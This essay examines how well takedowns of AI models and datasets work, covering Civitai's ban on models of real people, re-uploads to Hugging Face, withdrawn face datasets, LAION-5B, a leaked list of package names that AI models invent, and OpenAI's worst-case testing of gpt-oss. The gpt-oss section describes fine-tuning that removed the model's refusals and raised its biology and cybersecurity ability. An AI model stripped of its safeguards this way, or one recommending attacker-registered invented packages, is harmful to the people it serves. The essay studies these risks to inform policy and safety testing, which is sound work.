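Most of the banned models were add-on files, which can't make a picture by themselves. They steer the output of a complete image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, toward whatever they were trained on, which might be a drawing style or one person's face. The most common type, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores a compact correction to the generator's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a block of a million weights (1,000 rows by 1,000 columns), the correction might be two thin strips of 8,000 numbers each, which multiply out to a full-sized block. The files are therefore small and quick to copy.

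Models of real people are also easy to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many makers had used as few as 20 photographs of a person, and that a good home computer was enough. So anyone with both can replace a deleted file, whereas reproducing GPT-2 in 2019 took about $50,000 worth of computing.

Civitai had long prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its own pages, but it allowed AI models of them. Maiberg (2025) reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that people downloaded a model of a person, combined it on their own machines with one made for sexual content, and posted the results elsewhere. Their targets included film stars, barely known streamers and private individuals. Even if Civitai had enforced its rule perfectly, it would still have supplied the models used to make these pictures. It also let users pay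 for commissioned work, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that requests for tools that steer AI models dominated that market.

### How many there were

Hawkins and colleagues collected the metadata of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or an average of about 430 each. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, in one case to a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

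For ethical reasons the researchers did not generate any images, so they inferred the models' purposes from names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 77 models "nude". The small number of "nude" tags is poor evidence of innocent use, because the tag could have drawn attention to a purpose that Civitai's rules were meant to discourage. In a second sample, the researchers read through 15,349 variants of two popular families of image generator on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these variants depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. Only 197 of those depicting identifiable people were on Hugging Face.

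Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different marker, Civitai's "person of interest" flag. They gathered metadata on the 221,304 add-on files that Civitai hosted in January 2025 and found the flag on 33,804 of them, or 15.27%. To learn who the targets were, they extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This identified 8,243 people, most commonly actors. The method can recognize only people with a public record, so it misses private individuals, who probably have the least money and help for getting such images removed.

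The two totals are within 2% of each other even though the researchers used very different methods, which makes both more credible. Both are well below the 50,000 that Civitai later deleted, but the collection was growing. Users uploaded almost 2,400 such models in December 2024 alone. At that rate, they would have added about 11,000 more by late May, which would account for most of the gap.

### Payment companies force the decision

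Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first made smaller concessions in the spring of 2025. It banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money with likenesses of real people, and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The changes did not satisfy its payment processor, which cut the site off. From 23 May, users could no longer buy Civitai's on-site currency or start a membership by card, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

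Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced that the platform would remove all models and images of real people, famous or private, even innocent ones. Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law signed that week against non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

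Payment companies had pushed Civitai into banning models of real people within weeks, which press reports since 2023 had failed to do. Civitai needed card payments to sell its services, so it could not wait out this pressure as it had waited out bad publicity. The rule made no exception for satire or for people who had agreed to a model of themselves. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and somebody might well have wanted to use them to mock him. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let some models return.

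Before deleting the models, Civitai let uploaders access their own for "a short period of time" but blocked other users. Announcing a date in advance would have spared users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 some trouble, but on Civitai it would mainly have helped people who wanted to copy the models while they could.

Some users had started archiving early. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of harmful image models on eight hubs, found that a large number of Civitai models appeared in an outside archive on 24 April, the day after the site tightened its rules. In May users organized an archiving project on Discord, a chat service, and it soon had over 100 members. But Civitai hid the models sooner than they expected, and one member told Maiberg that there "are many thousands such models which cannot be backed up." In a Telegram channel for people making non-consensual pornography, users urged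 each other to save what they could and complained that the models had already gone. The original makers still had their own files, however, and could upload them elsewhere.

### The copies on Hugging Face

By mid-July the Discord group had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported over 5,000 of them there, about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. At least that many survived, since the count leaves out copies on other sites and private disks.

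The uploaders gave the models generic names such as "Test model", so visitors to Hugging Face could not tell whom they depicted. 404 Media identified them using a spreadsheet compiled by Wagner and Cetinic, which listed the deleted models and each file's SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face could have asked for the same list and removed every file with a matching hash, whatever its name. There is no public sign that the company tried this.

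Hugging Face's rules may not have forbidden all of these models. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people, only on sexual content made without consent. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a broader policy line against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and concluded that every model of an identifiable person they found there probably broke it. The broader reading fits the company's conduct better, since one of its founders cited consent when it removed the singing Xi Jinping in 2023. On either reading, the models openly intended for pornography broke the rules.

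Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up. Dozens had explicit file names, and at least one was meant for making sexual images of an actress in which she looked like a teenager. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was always working to identify such content, and asked for reports of it. She did not say whether anyone was searching for the models proactively.

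Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models in its article. By 24 July the company had removed some of them, but others remained, including a video model of the same actress. The accounts that had uploaded the most models were also still up. Hugging Face had not used the list to look any further, and Transformer had little trouble finding more models from those accounts.

### How available the models remained

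Many of the banned models still exist, since people had downloaded them millions of times before May 2025. But the archivists' complaints suggest that the ban removed some models from public view. A model that few people had downloaded may now exist only on its maker's computer.

Wang and colleagues give the broadest count of models that survive a ban. They found 23,947 harmful models on the eight hubs by the end of May 2026, counting versions and copies separately. Hubs had mirrored 40.76% of them, and 11.99% were still accessible after their original platform banned them. These percentages are weak evidence about Civitai's ban in particular, because most of the models were made to generate sexual images in general and only 935 were made to reproduce a real person's likeness.

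That last number is better evidence of how easy the models are to find. Civitai alone hosted more than 30,000 models of real people in early 2025, while a search of eight hubs a year after the ban found fewer than a thousand. The counting methods differ too much to calculate a decline. Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and kept only models whose pages advertised a harmful use, so they would have missed a file called "Test model". But somebody searching a hub for a celebrity's name would miss it too. Openly labeled models of real people have probably become much harder to find, even where the files are still online.

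404 Media (2025) reported that many Civitai users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art, but in July that site also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described makers as running out of easy places to host their work. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) noted that some models that broke the rules stayed accessible after removals.

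Support declined mainly on hosted services. Civitai's own image generator dropped Stability AI's core models on 30 July 2025 because Stability AI had changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit content, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai's decision did not affect programs on people's own computers. An add-on file needs the base model it was made for, and mirrors still supply even old ones like Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wang and colleagues also found two companies offering 3,930 of the harmful models in their study through an API.

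Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people downloaded or used the models of real people after the ban. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues recorded about 78,000 downloads a month for the 197 such models on Hugging Face. Repeating that measurement in the autumn of 2025, with the re-uploads included, would have shown roughly how much of Civitai's traffic had moved there.

Research on the forums where people share the resulting images gives only indirect evidence. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in 4chan posts about models and other tools in July and August 2025, and suggested that sharing might have moved there from Civitai. This is plausible, but people also ask where to find models more often when they become hard to find, so the rise could also mean that the ban was working.

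*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies a closely related case, the closure of a major deepfake pornography site on 4 May 2025, a week after it had become nearly certain that the Take It Down Act would pass. To estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure, the researchers compared deepfake sections of other forums with sections for other pornography. Sharing and requests for deepfakes increased on those forums, so activity had moved instead of falling overall. Civitai's ban came 18 days after the closure, and any reduction it caused in the supply of images was too small to prevent that increase.

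Abusers may also need these files less than they used to. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined 24,105 sexual images and videos posted on a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because an important earlier study covered a site that allowed only celebrities. But newer tools can work from a single photograph, so someone targeting a classmate does not need one of these files. The shared files that Cui and colleagues found were overwhelmingly of famous women, so famous women are the most likely to benefit from a ban on such files.

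### Many makers, few redistributors

Copying can depend heavily on a few people, as a study of a different kind of model shows. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original modified language models on Hugging Face, which had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times each. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies.

Copies remain online after the original page is removed, and the host has to find each one. If a few accounts made most of the copies, though, the host can remove many of them by closing those accounts, without identifying each file first.

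The Civitai models followed a similar pattern. Many people made them, with 2,804 uploading at least one model tagged "Celebrity" and half of those uploading only one. The most active person had uploaded 975, less than 3% of the total. But Transformer found that just a few Hugging Face accounts had uploaded most of the copies from Civitai, and one mentioned the archiving project in its profile. Hugging Face could have removed those copies by closing the accounts, without having to work out whom each generically named file depicted.

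Closing an account removes its copies, but other accounts may hold the same models, so removing half the copies may remove far fewer than half the models. The owner of a closed account can also open another, and committed archivists have the files on their own disks. Still, they would have to upload thousands of files again and tell people where to find them, which takes more work each time than closing an account. The models would most likely become harder to get, though nearly all would still exist. Hugging Face could have tried this with little effort in July 2025, so its decision to leave the accounts open is hard to defend.

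### Laws against the tools themselves

Once a file is on somebody's computer, the host can do nothing about it, but a law can still apply to whoever made or keeps it. In July 2025, sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but Transformer noted that neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines go up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's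 AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he had wanted to go after the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

The ban covers tools built for the purpose and services that lack sufficient protection against such use. How it applies to an add-on file is less clear. The file can't generate anything until someone loads it into an image generator, so its maker could argue that it is a component, not an AI system. A regulator could answer that a file made for sexual images of one named woman has no other purpose. Purpose matters under the new rule, as Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority explained in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. A file that reproduces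 a face and that its maker describes as suitable for any kind of picture would be a harder case. People who make images at home may also escape the ban on use, because the AI Act of 2024 exempted individuals acting for purely personal reasons from the duties of users. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The bill was still before Parliament that July, when Transformer reported on the re-uploads. Because the offence includes possession, it would apply to an archivist who keeps such a file and never shares it. Police could identify a known file on a seized disk by its hash. The offence would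 not cover models of adults, which made up nearly all of what Civitai deleted.

So far the EU ban has had little visible effect on the best-known services. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which Politico reported and UA.News relayed in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission began with large companies that lead people to such services, asking Google, Apple and Meta that same day what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading. These companies are easy to find and have a great deal to lose, as Civitai did when its card payments stopped, while an anonymous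 archivist outside the EU has much less reason to worry about a fine.

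## Withdrawn datasets: what has been measured after a takedown

Hardly anyone has measured how much people use a model after a takedown. There are better figures for datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train and test models. As with model weights, anyone who has a dataset's files can copy them, share them and make new versions. Researchers usually name the datasets they used in their papers, and programmers often name them in their code, so people who keep using a dataset after its creators withdraw it leave a public record.

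### Two datasets that went offline in 2019

In 2016 Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million pictures of people they called celebrities, for work on face recognition. The same year, a group at Duke University published DukeMTMC, video footage from the university's campus for testing software that follows people from one camera to another. In 2019 Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, along with journalists, revealed that many of the "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people and that the people in both datasets had not given consent. Companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets. The creators took the data offline that April.

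*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined what researchers did after datasets were withdrawn. From a list of 54 datasets of faces and people, the study chose the two most cited that their creators had withdrawn, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. It added Labeled Faces in the Wild, the most cited of all, which was still available. In December 2020, the team used an academic search service to find papers citing the three datasets or their better-known derivatives. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled a fifth of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild, spread over the years of publication. The samples contained 946 different papers, and Peng checked whether each one used the data or only mentioned it.

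| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset after withdrawal | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still online with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub projects still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| of which the original | 11 | 1 |
| of which derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| of which trained models | 26 | 0 |

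The sample covers a fifth of the papers, so 73 uses imply about 365 in the whole collection, and 54 imply about 270. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search missed some papers and some derivatives. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the researchers' blog post about this work, reports at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC and appeared after its takedown, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

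Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these researchers may have started work before April 2019, or had a paper under review when the data disappeared. They didn't estimate how many papers would have used the datasets if the creators had left them online, so the withdrawals may have reduced use considerably, even though it continued on a large scale.

### Why the derivatives mattered more than the original

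Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, yet their 2020 sample contained more uses of DukeMTMC than of MS-Celeb-1M, which anyone could still download from two archives. Nearly all the DukeMTMC papers used a derivative, and 63 of the 73 uses were of DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers had cropped images of people from the video frames, using position markings that came with the original, to test whether software could recognize the same person in different pictures. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could do this automatically. The derivative was already more popular than the original and stayed online.

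Researchers probably also had a professional reason to keep using DukeMTMC-ReID. To show that a new method beat those in earlier papers, they had to test it on the same pictures.

After its takedown, MS-Celeb-1M remained in use mostly through face recognition models that people had trained on it and published. Others could use these models as they were or adapt them to new tasks, and the models would keep working even if every copy of the dataset disappeared. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects that had released such models, and all but one were still offering them.

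Microsoft's license should have prevented much of this, because it allowed only noncommercial research with MS-Celeb-1M and prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives. Only three of the 21 projects limited their models to noncommercial use. Nine had licenses that allow commercial use, and nine had no license. It is unclear whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on the data. When users asked about this, a representative of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, called it "a subjective matter of comfort" and declined to give an official answer.

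Microsoft's takedown made the license even less effective because it also removed the license terms from the website. Peng and colleagues could find the terms only in an archived copy. Someone who downloaded the dataset from a torrent in 2020 would have had trouble learning that Microsoft had prohibited sharing it that way.

DukeMTMC's Creative Commons license let people share and adapt the dataset for noncommercial purposes, and all four derived datasets that Peng and colleagues examined kept the noncommercial condition. But the license also let anyone who had the footage keep sharing it after the takedown, as Apache 2.0 did with WizardLM-2. The creators could permit this as copyright holders, but they could not give permission on behalf of the people they had filmed.

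### Twenty-one projects, then four

A later study, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023), appears to show that use of MS-Celeb-1M fell sharply. It cites Peng and colleagues for the 21 GitHub projects and reports finding only four on 10 December 2022. It concludes that the number of systems using withdrawn datasets is falling.

The two counts are not comparable because the researchers looked for different things in different ways. Peng and colleagues looked for published models. They followed links from research papers, then searched GitHub for the name of each of six types of model and examined the first ten results. Chen and colleagues looked for machine learning systems that used the dataset, and searched by the dataset's name. On GitHub they found only tools for cleaning the data, so they tried Google, which led them to 13 projects,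 four of which they counted. A project that offers a face recognition model under the model's own name could easily be among the 21 but not appear in a search for "MS-Celeb-1M".

The same search found only two projects using DukeMTMC, although researchers had used it in hundreds of papers two years earlier, so the search probably missed many others. Rechecking the original 21 projects would have shown how many were still online, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

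Their figure for popular machine learning projects on GitHub is easier to interpret. Of the 263 projects they examined, 116 listed the datasets they used, and six of those (about 5%) used a withdrawn dataset. The other 147 may have used withdrawn datasets too, but their pages didn't list which datasets they used.

### What creators told their users

A researcher who finds a dead link can't tell whether the server is down, the project has ended or somebody has raised a serious objection. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared how the creators of six datasets responded to criticism.

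| Dataset | Outside criticism | What the creators did and said |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive labels on pictures of people | Removed over 600,000 images in 2019 and kept the rest online |
| Tiny Images | Slurs used as labels, offensive images | Withdrew it in 2020, explained why and asked people to delete their copies |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Pictures of private people without their consent | Deleted it without a notice, then told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over" |
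| DukeMTMC | Pictures of people without their consent | Deleted it without a notice, then apologized in a student newspaper |
| MegaFace | Possible breach of an Illinois law on biometric data | Posted a notice that the project had met its goals and was a burden to maintain |
| HRT Transgender | Use of people's YouTube videos without their consent | Removed the page and told a reporter that the dataset had contained only links |

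Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to stop using the data. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized and admitted that the group had broken the rules of the university's ethics board by recording outdoors and by making the footage available without protections. But he published the apology in Duke's student newspaper, where a researcher in another country was unlikely to see it. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts seeking DukeMTMC or MS-Celeb-1M after the withdrawals. Two of the posters mentioned the privacy investigations and asked for the data anyway, so a clearer notice would not have deterred everyone.

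Tiny Images contained 80 million pictures, each only 32 pixels wide and high, which its creators had collected automatically by searching the web for words from a database of English. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included racist and misogynist slurs. The creators withdrew the whole set, saying the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones. Their notice also reached Papers with Code, a site where researchers looked up datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the site's page for Tiny Images, with a warning at the top that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used".

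The notice that Tiny Images' creators posted was much better than a dead link, but there is little evidence on whether it reduced use. Luccioni and colleagues report that the dataset was still circulating widely two years later. Chen and colleagues found two projects using it, the same number as for DukeMTMC, whose creators had posted no notice. These counts are too small, and the search behind them too weak, to show whether the notice worked.

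The notice also left users to decide for themselves what to do about datasets derived from Tiny Images. Two much smaller ones, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remain standard tests for image recognition, and ten of the popular projects that Chen and colleagues examined used CIFAR data. The objections to Tiny Images may not apply to the CIFAR datasets, since their labels are mostly everyday things such as airplanes and cats.

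### Proposed procedures

Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone withdrawing a dataset should publish a report explaining the reasons, how access will end, which derivatives the problem affects, the timetable and how to appeal. They illustrate this with an imaginary dataset, FaceFeels, which contains six million faces from the web for training software to recognize emotions. The laboratory that made it decides that the people shown should have been asked and that the science is doubtful. It emails everyone who applied to download the dataset, asking them to stop using it. It also asks another site hosting a copy to delete the files within 30 days and post a note linking to the report.

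The report would also list who may still see the data. Historians, courts and researchers may need it, for instance to find out why a system trained on it makes certain mistakes. Luccioni and colleagues therefore want a restricted copy to remain available under stated conditions. This seems sensible, although for a dataset of faces it means somebody keeps the pictures against the wishes of the people in them.

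A further proposal is to give each dataset a permanent identifier and an entry in a central directory showing whether its creators have withdrawn it. Another is that conferences could then require authors to confirm that they had not used withdrawn data, and reject papers that had used it. Peng and colleagues also recommend checks by conferences, and that creators state in the license which derivatives people may make.

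A conference check is the most promising part, because it gives researchers a reason to stop that does not depend on their goodwill. But it would have been hard to carry out when Peng and colleagues did their study. None of the 38 datasets they encountered had a permanent identifier, and only six of the 60 papers they checked for this told readers where to get the data. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset or version the researchers had used, and a reviewer with only an afternoon for a paper would have failed more often.

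No study appears to have tested whether these procedures reduce use. The closest evidence comes from scientific journals, which have retracted flawed articles for decades and have formal ways to mark them. Peng and colleagues cite several studies showing that researchers continue to cite retracted articles, perhaps because the retraction isn't visible everywhere people find the text. In October 2024 Longjohn and colleagues wrote that there was still no standard process for withdrawing datasets, and that creators often withdrew one without giving a reason or telling people not to use it.

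### LAION-5B and the models already trained on it

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022. It is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions, and developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse images, over 1,000 of which he had confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, after removing more than 2,000 links with help from Stanford and child protection organizations in Canada and the United Kingdom.

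LAION withdrew its dataset more carefully than Microsoft or Duke did. It acknowledged the problem and gave researchers a replacement, so they had less reason to look for an old copy, although they had to wait eight months for the new one. There seem to be no published figures on how many people switched.

A list of links also has an advantage over a folder of pictures, because if a website deletes an abusive picture, the link stops working in every copy of the list, including copies LAION doesn't know about. But developers who had already downloaded the pictures still had them, and had to delete them from their own disks.

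The new list did not change existing models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway withdrew that same week. Retraining on the cleaned list might not prevent a model from producing abusive images of children either. An image generator can combine what it has learned from pornography with what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children, so it may be able to produce such images without having seen any.

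Regulators can have the models deleted if one company holds them all. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Ever to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had built from its users' pictures. That remedy would not have worked for Stable Diffusion, because no single company held all the copies.

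### A leaked list of package names

The studies of face datasets counted uses but didn't measure how much harm the remaining copies did. An accident in 2026 let one researcher look for harm directly. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) studied the names that AI models make up when they recommend software packages that don't exist. Programmers install packages, or ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI and npm. An attacker can register an invented name, upload malicious code and wait for somebody to follow a model's advice to install it. Churilov gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. By his corrected count, all five invented the same 104 names. These were the most useful to an attacker, because registering just one could reach users of every model.

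On 29 April Churilov sent the list, which was somewhat longer then, in confidence to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day he uploaded it by mistake to his project's public GitHub page, and the research archive Zenodo stored a copy that people downloaded 20 times. He noticed on 23 July. Three days later, somebody copied the whole GitHub project, including the list. Churilov deleted the folder containing the list in August, but GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so anyone could still open it. On 7 November he erased the project's history and restricted access to the archived files. The other person's copy is still public, and it would not exist if Churilov had made the project private on the day he noticed.

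Churilov then used the accidental leak as a natural experiment, following a plan he had written before checking the registries. If the leak had helped attackers, people should have registered the exposed names more often than similar names that had stayed private. For the main test, he compared exposed names that all five models had invented with private names that exactly four had invented, matched by length and by how often the models used them. People had registered none of the 87 exposed names and two of the 101 private ones. Across all the names in the study, the rate was about 1% in both groups (one of 104 exposed names and 24 of 2,178 private ones). The one exposed name that was registered had also appeared in an earlier version of his paper, and the package under it was empty.

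The leak therefore had no visible effect, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one. Churilov calculates that it could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. Even with no registrations among 87 names, the true rate could be around 3%, three times the normal rate. He also can't say how many people saw the list, beyond the 20 downloads and the one public copy. A registered name doesn't prove an attack either, since researchers and defenders reserve names too.

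The effect is probably small, however, because an attacker could make a similar list without finding Churilov's. He estimates that a study of this size costs about $1,160 in fees to the model providers. The leak added risk by saving an attacker roughly that much money and some programming time. At least one attacker evidently did not need the leaked list, because one of the private names appeared on npm with malicious code.

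The registries could also make the list useless without finding any copies of it. PyPI can prohibit a name so that nobody can register it. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules already blocked all but 41 of the names he had disclosed.

### From datasets to models

The importance of derivatives is the finding most likely to apply to models. Users of a withdrawn model often have a derivative, just as most users of DukeMTMC had DukeMTMC-ReID. A developer that withdraws a model because of a serious flaw should therefore say which derivatives share the flaw and contact the people who publish them. Gated access would help because it gives the developer a list of people to contact, as in the FaceFeels example. Microsoft's experience with MS-Celeb-1M suggests that the developer should also leave the license online after removing the files.

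Pressure from colleagues is a much weaker deterrent for withdrawn models than for withdrawn datasets. Academics publish under their own names and need reviewers to accept their work, so a conference can deter them from using a withdrawn dataset. Someone who uses a withdrawn language model to write fraudulent emails doesn't need reviewers' approval. A published model is also ready to use, whereas someone with MS-Celeb-1M has to train a model before they can recognize faces.

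The value of deleting one copy among many also differs between datasets and models. A person filmed at Duke can reasonably object to any stranger having the footage, so each deleted copy does some good even if hundreds remain. With a model that writes spam, the harm comes from using it, so deleting a copy helps only if its owner would otherwise have misused it. Creators can also remove one person's picture from a dataset and publish the rest. Removing that picture's influence from a trained model is much harder, although researchers are working on methods called "machine unlearning" to do this.

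The lack of similar figures for models is not evidence that model takedowns work better. Peng and colleagues could count uses because researchers had cited the data, but most people who run a model at home don't cite it. The closest substitute is download counts, which model hubs record for a model, its mirrors and its derivatives. Hubs could publish these counts for the months before and after each takedown.

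## OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025: testing the worst case before an irreversible release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the first it had released this way since the full GPT-2 almost six years earlier. It chose Apache 2.0, the license that let people keep sharing WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted it, so it could not count on a takedown if it had misjudged the risk. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, and compared the result with models that people could already get.

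OpenAI also had reasons to want the tests to go well. Chinese developers were leading in open-weight models, and in July the US government had declared such models a strategic asset. Stanford researchers quoted in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* thought this competition had probably made American developers and officials more willing to accept the risks.

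### Testing what others could make of the model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers often judge an open model's risk by how reliably it refuses harmful requests, which covers only the published version. OpenAI's tests, which the paper reports, show how misleading this can be. On a set of long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

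The team called its method malicious fine-tuning. The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of ability. Then it trained one version to do as well as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept both versions private.

OpenAI imagined an adversary who had technical skill, relevant data and at least $1 million worth of computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The assumption that they couldn't build one depends more on expertise than on money. The main training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An adversary with several million dollars could pay for that, though perhaps not for the failed attempts that usually come before it.

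OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI that improves AI, but the team did no malicious fine-tuning in that area because it thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold.

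The other aim was to find out whether gpt-oss would add much to what existing open models could do. The team compared it with three Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High.

### Biology

Wallace and colleagues ran four main biology tests. Most of them measure ordinary laboratory skills that an attacker would also need.

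| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Better | No clear difference |
| Knowledge that usually comes from experience | 80% | Worse | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better |

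The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the second test and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

The comparison with open rivals probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a web browser but gave neither to the rivals in its main tests, saying it lacked the capacity to retrain them all. The rivals might have scored higher if an adversary had given them the same help, which makes the finding of a small difference more convincing. The lead on the last test in the table is harder to explain this way, because even the original gpt-oss clearly beat its rivals there and none of the models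 could have found the procedures online. Wallace and colleagues conceded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

OpenAI also checked a safeguard it had applied before training, when it filtered hazardous biology out of the data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Cutting the material by half had no visible effect, though this doesn't show that removing all of it would fail.

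### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 12 attempts.

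Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but making them on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to plan and carry out a sequence of steps. No model succeeded unaided. The paper and the model card differ on whether any succeeded with hints, perhaps because the paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released one.

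Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools badly or abandoned a promising approach. Extra practice at hacking didn't fix these weaknesses. But developers work hardest to fix them in each new model, so a result that was reassuring about gpt-oss offered little reassurance about its successors.

### What outside reviewers changed

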